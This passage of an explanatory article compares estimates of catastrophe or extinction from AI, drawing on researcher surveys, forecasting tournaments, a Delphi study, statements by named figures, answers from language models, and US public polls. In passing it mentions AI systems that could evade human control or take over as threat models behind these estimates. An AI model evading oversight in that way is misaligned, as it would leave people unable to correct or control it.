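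Suppose the UCL respondents held the same views as the ESPAI respondents, and everyone who wrote about existential risk would also have given it at least a 10 percent chance. Then roughly 51 of every 100 researchers would give it at least a 10 percent chance, and about 48 of those 51 would name some other worry first.

Nobody can infer a person's main worry about AI from the probability they give to catastrophe, or the reverse. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI can easily worry more about a harm that has already begun, such as fraud. A colleague who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent might still name extinction as their main worry, because nothing else would matter as much if it happened.

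The UCL question is good evidence of what researchers think of unprompted, and strong evidence against any claim that most of them see extinction as the main problem with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and call the result a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". It may be a corrective to how often the news mentions those risks, but it can't show that researchers consider them small, because the team didn't ask how likely anything was.

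O'Donovan and colleagues' criticism of ESPAI is stronger. They argue that asking experts for a probability hides how uncertain they are. If one researcher answers 10 percent after years of thought and another answers 10 percent because he has no idea, their answers look the same in the data.

The UCL survey also supports ESPAI's finding that hope and fear often go together. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work, is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful has reason to see both greater benefits and greater dangers in it. Across the whole sample, 87 percent thought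 the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

### Two small surveys from autumn 2026

ESPAI and the UCL team last collected answers in 2024. Two news organisations polled researchers later, after Coxon's resignation put the subject on front pages.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers or preprints on AI or machine learning. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 38 percent chose misuse by people as the greatest danger of the next ten years, 28 percent chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20 percent chose misaligned AI. It also reports that 48.5 percent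 expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

Misalignment drew much more concern here than in the UCL survey, where 4 percent wrote about alignment and control. Two more years of progress in AI may have changed some minds, but the format probably matters more. Cybernews offered a short list of broad categories, so answers were divided among far fewer options than the 50 or so concerns that an open question can produce.

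Cybernews had only 103 respondents, so even if it had picked them at random, its result of 42 percent would mean that the true share was probably between about 32 and 52 percent. That would rule out the idea that hardly any researchers take catastrophe seriously. But the range includes ESPAI's 51 percent, so the result can't show whether opinion has changed since that survey, especially as the two surveys asked about different outcomes.

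The surveys differ on the pace of development by more than chance can explain. In the Cybernews survey, 55 percent wanted to slow down the most advanced systems (39 percent) or temporarily halt them (16 percent), while only 34 percent of ESPAI's 2024 respondents preferred a slower pace. But Cybernews asked specifically about the most advanced systems and offered a halt as an option. It also ran its survey a month after Coxon's post, when people with strong views may have been especially keen to answer. The 21-point difference could reflect a real change in opinion, the new wording or a different mix of respondents. A larger sample recruited in the same way wouldn't show which, because it would reduce only the error due to chance.

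In November, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI causes "humanity's downfall". Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper defined this as extinction or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI before 2050. ESPAI's general question has similar wording but no time limit.

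Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60 and 80 percent. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

With only 50 people, three estimates of around 70 percent would add about four percentage points to the average. They also come from colleagues at one university, who may well have discussed the subject with each other. A survey like this can show that informed people hold a wide range of opinions, but not how common each view is.

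The people who refused to estimate also matter for interpreting other surveys. Someone who thinks the question has no sensible answer can either skip it, which leaves an average of only those willing to guess, or make up a number, which adds a figure they don't believe to the average.

### People who work on the risk

Estimates are much higher among AI safety specialists. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. In ESPAI's 2024 round, only about a quarter of published AI researchers gave 25 percent or more. The lowest answer at the summit was 5 percent, the same as ESPAI's median in 2023.

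The summit's question didn't mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war, engineered pandemics or anything else that might end human control before 2100. At least one had nuclear war in mind. AI probably accounts for most of the total, since these people work mostly on AI, but the figure for AI alone would be somewhat lower.

They also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One wrote that the chance of extinction was below 10 percent, but that permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility and might not be bad. Another refused to count as disempowerment a future in which AI systems are in charge but human preferences still shape the outcome.

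Despite these high estimates, respondents leaned very slightly, on average, towards spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI after 2032 accounted for nearly all of that lean, while those who expected it sooner tended to want more. Asked where people working on existential risk should put more effort, 73 percent chose the danger that a person or group uses AI to seize power. When respondents could pick up to three kinds of work that most needed extra resources, only 15 percent picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that the field is held back by a lack of talent rather than money.

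### Estimates by named people

Newspapers quote individuals more often than they cite surveys. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* collected several such statements in September 2026, and QUT's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* includes an earlier one by Geoffrey Hinton.

| Person | When | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
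| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Earlier | Human extinction | Thirty years | 10–20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2025 book | Everyone dies | None, but assumes that someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Near-certain, no percentage |
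| Yoshua Bengio | March 2026 | AI models that could evade human control | "On the horizon" | No percentage |
| Yann LeCun | – | – | – | Dismisses such percentages as gut feelings |

Hinton's two answers differ more than they appear to. A 10 percent risk in every decade would add up to about 27 percent over three decades (1 − 0.9³), which is above his earlier range. He may have become more worried, he may think most of the danger will come in the next ten years, or he may not have intended this much precision. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and his wording suggests that he was judging a number already in circulation, perhaps the one Hubinger had just published. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless introduced his remark as a statement that there is a 10 percent chance.

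Hinton and LeCun mostly agree that such probabilities are guesses. Hinton has said on CNN that anyone who gives one is "just making a wild guess". They disagree about whether a guess of this size is a reason for alarm.

Yudkowsky's claim is conditional on someone building superhuman AI with present methods, so comparing it with Hubinger's requires an estimate of how likely that is. A person could accept everything in Yudkowsky's book and still put the overall risk at 20 percent if they expected governments to stop such systems from being built. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of "civilizational catastrophe", which need not involve human extinction.

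These quotations, like the signatures on the *Statement on AI Risk*, can't show how common a view is. Reporters rarely seek out researchers who have no estimate and no strong feelings.

### Does the work make people worried?

Safety specialists may give high estimates because people who are already worried are more likely to choose the job. Imagine 1,000 computer science graduates, of whom 100 put the risk at 30 percent and 900 put it at 3 percent. If one in five of the worried graduates and one in a hundred of the others go into safety work, the field gains 20 worried people and 9 unworried ones. The median estimate among these 29 people is 30 percent, ten times the median for all the graduates, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind.

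Working in safety can also change people's views. Safety researchers spend their days reading about ways AI could go wrong, mostly among colleagues who share their concern. Someone who came to think the danger was negligible would have a reason to leave. Critics of the summit survey made a similar complaint, saying the organisers had invited people partly for their views, recommended memos to read and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

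People who build more capable systems face the same pressures in the other direction, and their salaries and friendships make it easier to believe that things will go well.

Specialists may also give higher numbers because people who study the problem closely find good reasons to worry. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because specialists would give higher numbers under any of them. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they encountered the arguments for worrying.

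*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after an evening event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens everyone's survival. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions.

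The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (61 percent) gave the same answer both times, while 29 of the 89 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. How much people already knew made a large difference:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
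| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

So an hour of argument can move newcomers a good deal, which makes it plausible that years in the field would shape a person's views. The drop among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The study can't show whether the changes lasted or made anyone's views more accurate. It had no comparison group that heard a sceptic instead, and some people may have raised their answers because the speaker had just urged them to worry. Soares was also one of the study's two authors.

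The starting figure of 50.5 percent also needs careful interpretation. The survey used ESPAI's general question but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The estimate is therefore conditional, and anyone who expects governments to step in would give a lower one without that assumption. People also chose from seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%", and the authors counted each answer as the middle of its range, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million would count as 2.5 percent in the average.

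The people who came were also unusually worried before the talk, when 93 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. When Harvard's undergraduate association asked 273 students about the same statement in 2024, about 40 percent agreed.

### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question. Their median answer was 10 percent, the same as the researchers' in 2024. Nearly nine in ten answers gave loss of human control over AI as the most likely cause.

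Kauk concludes that the models' answers, though similar, are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models were trained on much of the same text, including reports of earlier surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

The spread of the answers supports the same conclusion. The middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of human researchers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The models' range is much closer to that of ESPAI's published medians and means, which all lie between 5 and 19 percent for its direct questions up to 2023. We would expect this pattern if the models had absorbed the headlines about these surveys but few of the individual opinions behind them.

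More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may identify more danger. Or they may just reproduce more of what people have written about it. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and seeing whether its answer changes.

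## What do forecasters and expert panels estimate?

ESPAI's respondents did not see one another's answers. In structured elicitation, participants give reasons for their estimates, read one another's estimates and reasons, and then revise their estimates. They may notice that they misread a question, and they can share relevant facts. But they may also move towards the majority view without good reason, so organisers often hide who wrote what.

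Some of these studies recruit people who are good at forecasting in general. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that expert predictions are often too vague to check. His solution was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Researchers call the people with the best records "superforecasters". Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

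Researchers have tested forecasting skill only over periods much shorter than the time left until 2100. No one could ever confirm that a forecast of human extinction was correct, because no one would be left to check.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The report by Karger and colleagues describes four stages:

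1. Each person made forecasts alone and wrote down the reasons.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. Mixed teams of experts and superforecasters discussed the same questions.
4. Each team read the arguments of another team, and its members made their final forecasts.

FRI offered rewards both for accurate forecasts and for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, as Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament*, explains. These are the final medians for 2100:

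| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. The two groups also ranked the dangers differently. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century (4 percent versus 2.13 percent), according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

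The extinction figures of 0.38 and 3 percent exclude futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, while ESPAI's questions include them. This difference in definition could explain part of the gap between those figures and ESPAI's 5 and 10 percent.

The experts' and superforecasters' views mostly did not converge. Few people changed their views much, despite four months of discussion and prizes for persuading others. The organisers had hoped the two groups would converge, with experts contributing knowledge and superforecasters contributing judgement.

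The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could not wait until 2100 to reward good judgement, so it also asked participants to predict one another's answers. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk, according to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Skill at predicting other people's opinions may go with good judgement about the world, but it is a weak test of it, because a person can correctly predict a mistaken consensus.

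### Why the two sides stayed apart

FRI then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 people, some very concerned about AI and others sceptical. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The organisers wanted people with opposing views, so this gap doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.

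The project found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they had not taken each other seriously. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events would largely settle the dispute. But different expectations for the years up to 2030 explained little of the gap. FRI found more evidence that the groups disagreed about the longer run and about how the world works in general. A sceptic might start from how rarely any technology has killed people on such a scale, while a concerned participant might start from what usually happens to a species when a more capable one appears. Neither starting point is absurd, and no near-term event would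 force either side to abandon its own.

### The 2026 panel

In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI asks the same groups new questions in repeated waves, collects their reasons and scores their forecasts as the answers become known. The panel includes AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, FRI asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years.

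The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians. The superforecasters' medians come from Insider.gr, a Greek news site that carried a Bloomberg article in translation. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' estimates if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

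| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Risk estimates depend more on how fast AI is assumed to progress than on which group is asked. For 2050 and 2100, experts put the risk five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, while their overall medians were only about twice the superforecasters'. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

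The experts' median is lower than in the 2022 tournament, when it was 12 percent by 2100, while the superforecasters' median has barely changed. FRI recruited the two groups of experts separately and worded the questions differently, so the lower median doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

FRI's summary gives the public's forecast only for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 35 percent among the public, 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters. Superforecasters thought serious harm from AI more likely than experts did, even though they thought mass death less likely, so their low estimates of catastrophe can't come simply from a belief that AI is harmless. Most of the smaller events forecasters had in mind involved cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure,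 which could do great damage while killing far fewer than 800 million people.

### The Delphi study

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions over several anonymous rounds and shows them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 272 experts from 37 countries. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

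The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, such as discrimination, false information and misaligned AI. Each person rated only the kinds they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something harder to measure, such as democracy or privacy.

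They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. These are some of the highest:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
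|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Mitigation lowered the expected severity of all 24 risks, but none fell below 5 percent. Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent.

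The roughly halved figures in the table suggest that experts think ordinary precautions would help a good deal. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations very briefly. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another strict laws. They also didn't ask which measures would work, so the results don't show which ones to fund.

The panel was not a neutral sample either. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three pieces of research on AI governance and risk, and some had put themselves forward. Like the leaders at the Summit on Existential Security, many had chosen to work on these problems, and they rated the risks they specialised in.

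### Why a Delphi figure is not a chance of extinction

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts see a one in five chance that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that "could kill millions". But the Delphi threshold can be met without any deaths, by either a loss of 100 billion dollars or a global collapse of democracy.

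The FBI recorded nearly 21 billion dollars of losses from online crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed the financial threshold of 100 billion dollars. An expert who added up losses over several years could give a high chance of "catastrophic" harm while thinking mainly of fraud. But AI plays a part in only some of this crime, and it isn't clear that every expert would have added up losses this way.

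Even the threshold of a million deaths is far from extinction, at about one in 8,300 of the people alive today. LEAP's threshold is a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the categories overlap, and the outcomes are probably correlated. If an AI system helped a terrorist group build a biological weapon, for example, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

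Most of the apparent conflict between "one in five" and "one in 300" comes from what each study counted as a catastrophe, and the estimates are much closer when the thresholds are similar. LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance of the smaller event by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16 percent by 2031, well within the range of the Delphi results for 2030. This is only a rough check, because it multiplies medians and because LEAP counts events with as few as 50 deaths. Even so, the same experts gave 0.3 percent for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030, about fifty times less.

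### Does forecasting skill carry over?

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions now have answers, so FRI can check who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of its 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so most. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

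| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

More recent forecasts have the same fault. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

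This is a reason to adjust the superforecasters' estimates upwards, since LEAP's respondents thought faster progress was more dangerous. It doesn't show how far to adjust them, because a forecaster who is wrong about how soon AI wins a mathematics medal can still be right that AI with such abilities is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both made mistakes about other subjects. For instance, both were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue.

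FRI also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The record so far therefore gives no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates or the experts' higher ones. The next set of forecasts can be checked in 2030.

More answers of the same kind would help less than one might hope, because ordinary scoring barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. A common method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.01 percent gets almost no penalty. Their scores are nearly the same, although their forecasts differ by a factor of 100. On an everyday question, saying 40 percent instead of 30 percent about something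 that doesn't happen adds 0.07 to the penalty, about 700 times the gap between those two forecasters. A person can therefore have an excellent record while overstating every tiny risk by a factor of 100.

The exaggeration would show up in a long enough record of forecasts. If 300 unrelated disasters each had a 1 percent chance of happening, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none did. But no forecaster has a record that long on global catastrophes.

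In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's standard set of questions. FRI now also asks four leading models about catastrophes. Their median estimate of the probability of one caused by AI is 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The 2050 estimate is about seven times the human superforecasters', although the models' answers ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. So forecasters of similar measured skill can still disagree widely about distant disasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how fast AI forecasters' accuracy falls on unusual kinds of questions. The models may also have learned human estimates from their training data, as Kauk suspected.

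### Do these probabilities mean anything?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on such numbers. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reissued in autumn 2026, they see three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

The first is to count similar events in the past. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident because they have records of many similar drivers. There are no such records for human extinction caused by AI. People have suggested comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

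Forecasters can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened if they have a reliable theory to work from. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity because the motion of asteroids follows known physical laws. Forecasters have no comparable theory to predict what AI companies, governments and future AI systems will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI extinction risk rest on personal judgement, and that putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of an estimate that nobody can justify to those harmed by the restrictions. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

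Harford is also sceptical of these numbers, but he sees some value in forecasting smaller losses of money or life, because people can check those forecasts and might learn something from them about larger losses. This would work best for disasters that grow out of smaller ones, such as cyberattacks, and less well for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which might have no smaller version to observe.

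Defenders of the estimates reply, as AI Impacts did for its survey, that governments have to act on some guess about the risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.1 percent for 2030 was the lowest overall estimate in the panel, but the Bloomberg article in Insider.gr called it far from reassuring because societies work hard to avoid much smaller dangers.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of ESPAI's 2024 respondents gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that outsiders have no expert consensus to follow. One reader replied that 2 percent and 17 percent would call for much the same response because both are far too high.

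The reader's point works well for precautions that impose little burden, which may be worth taking at any probability in the range. It works less well for burdensome ones. Suppose a restriction on AI were justified only if the chance of catastrophe by 2050 was above 1 percent. The LEAP experts' median of 2 percent would justify it but the superforecasters' 0.88 percent would not, and nobody has a good way to tell which group is right. In such a case, Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for better reasons than a median is hard to dismiss.

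Another of Hanania's readers noted that some forecasters with low estimates probably assume that governments will step in. LEAP's median expert gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These experts may have factored such restrictions into their low estimates, and if so, the estimates aren't evidence that the restrictions are unnecessary.

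## How worried is the public that AI could end humanity?

In 2026 US polls, between 27 and 73 percent of respondents took the prospect of AI wiping out humanity seriously. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, in which 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The lowest comes from a poll of registered voters at the start of June, in which 27 percent called extinction from AI likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

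Other results fall in between. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 45 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race. In mid-September, a week after Coxon's resignation, the research firm Public First ran a survey for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, for a total of 63 percent. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 percent said there was a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

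A year earlier, 53 percent of respondents to a Yahoo and YouGov survey said AI was likely to destroy humanity. Android Central reported that result under the headline *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. The table adds two 2023 polls by YouGov and one by Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group. Quoted words come from the questions or the published reports.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
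|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | The same, after different earlier questions | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 adults | Percentage chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
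| Yahoo and YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| YouGov | 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | The same as in April 2023 | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
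| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

Sampling error in the 2026 polls is about two to four points, too small to explain a range this wide. Differences between the questions could produce much of the range, even if every pollster had reached the same people. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3 percent could honestly say she is somewhat concerned, the risk is moderate, and extinction is not likely. Quinnipiac and Politico would count her as worried, but Yahoo would not.

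### Concern

People can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen, as most parents are about their child being kidnapped. An answer of "somewhat concerned" mixes how likely a person thinks the event is, how terrible it would be, and how easily they worry.

In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Nuclear weapons and world war ranked highest, with 66 percent at least somewhat concerned about each, followed by a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent). AI ranked fifth at 46 percent, ahead of an act of God (42 percent) and an asteroid (37 percent). An alien invasion ranked last at 25 percent.

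The figure for aliens shows roughly how many people will say they are concerned about almost any disaster a pollster names. One respondent in ten was concerned about all nine disasters. The figure for AI, 46 percent, is well above that level, so the format of the question doesn't explain all of the concern, but some of those respondents would probably have said they were concerned about anything on the list.

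Naming a cause also seems to make people more concerned. Before mentioning any particular danger, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43 percent were concerned, 23 points below the figure for nuclear weapons. Anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that the human race will end, so the general figure should be at least as high as the highest specific one.

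The same thing happened when YouGov asked whether people were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, without saying which. In *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent were concerned. Nuclear weapons and AI are both technologies, yet each has drawn more concern when named. People seem to answer according to what the words bring to mind, and "a technology" brings little to mind.

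### Likelihood

Asking people how likely extinction is, rather than how concerned they are about it, should keep their views of how bad it would be out of their answers. In April 2023 the two questions got similar results for AI, with 44 percent of respondents thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 46 percent concerned about it. But 62 percent thought an act of God likely to end humanity, while only 42 percent were concerned about one. Some religious people presumably expect such an ending and don't fear it.

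Survey answers about likelihood can also be inconsistent. In the Yahoo survey, 53 percent said AI was likely to destroy humanity, and Android Central reports that 61 percent said it was somewhat or very likely to keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". If everyone was asked both questions, at least 14 percent must have called both outcomes likely. They may have been thinking of weapons or accidents, which wouldn't require AI to be smarter than people. Or they may have used "somewhat likely" to mean only "possible".

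YouGov asked nearly the opposite question five months later, and 54% said that AI was likely to become more intelligent than people eventually or already had. Many people without a firm view probably agree that whatever the pollster describes is fairly likely, since opinion is unlikely to have really changed that much in five months. Any survey that asks whether AI will destroy humanity, without offering the contrary statement, will count some of these people among those who say it will.

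### Degrees of risk

Politico's scale lets people distinguish a moderate risk from a near-certainty, but the published figure depends on which answers the reporter counts. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt* reported that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. A reporter who counted only those who called the risk significant or destruction almost certain could have written that 37 percent of Americans see a serious danger.

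That stricter figure is close to the 33 percent who saw a "high risk" in the ABC survey a month later. Headlines about the two surveys could put the share of Americans who fear destruction by AI at nearly two thirds or at one third, even though the surveys found similar shares who think the danger is large. The comparison is rough because "significant" and "high" are different words and neither has a fixed meaning. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of everyone dying might reasonably call that moderate, significant or high.

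The 17 percent who told Politico that destruction was almost certain are harder to interpret. If they all meant it, about one American adult in six holds a view that only the most pessimistic AI researchers share. Some surely did mean it, but others may have picked the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI or distrust the people who make it. Asking when they expect the destruction to happen would help to tell these groups apart.

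### A number

In June 2023, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities asked people recruited online for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They adjusted the answers to match the US adult population and estimated that American adults would give a mean answer of 26 percent and a median of 15 percent, with the most common answer around 1 percent. They estimated that about 13 percent would answer exactly zero.

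These figures are consistent because a large group gives very low numbers while the other answers are spread across the whole range. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90 percent. The most common answer is 1 percent, the median (halfway between 10 and 20) is 15 percent, and the mean is 26.3 percent. Four people think extinction is very unlikely, and three think it is at least as likely as not. No single summary figure shows both groups, which is why Rethink Priorities recommends showing the full distribution.

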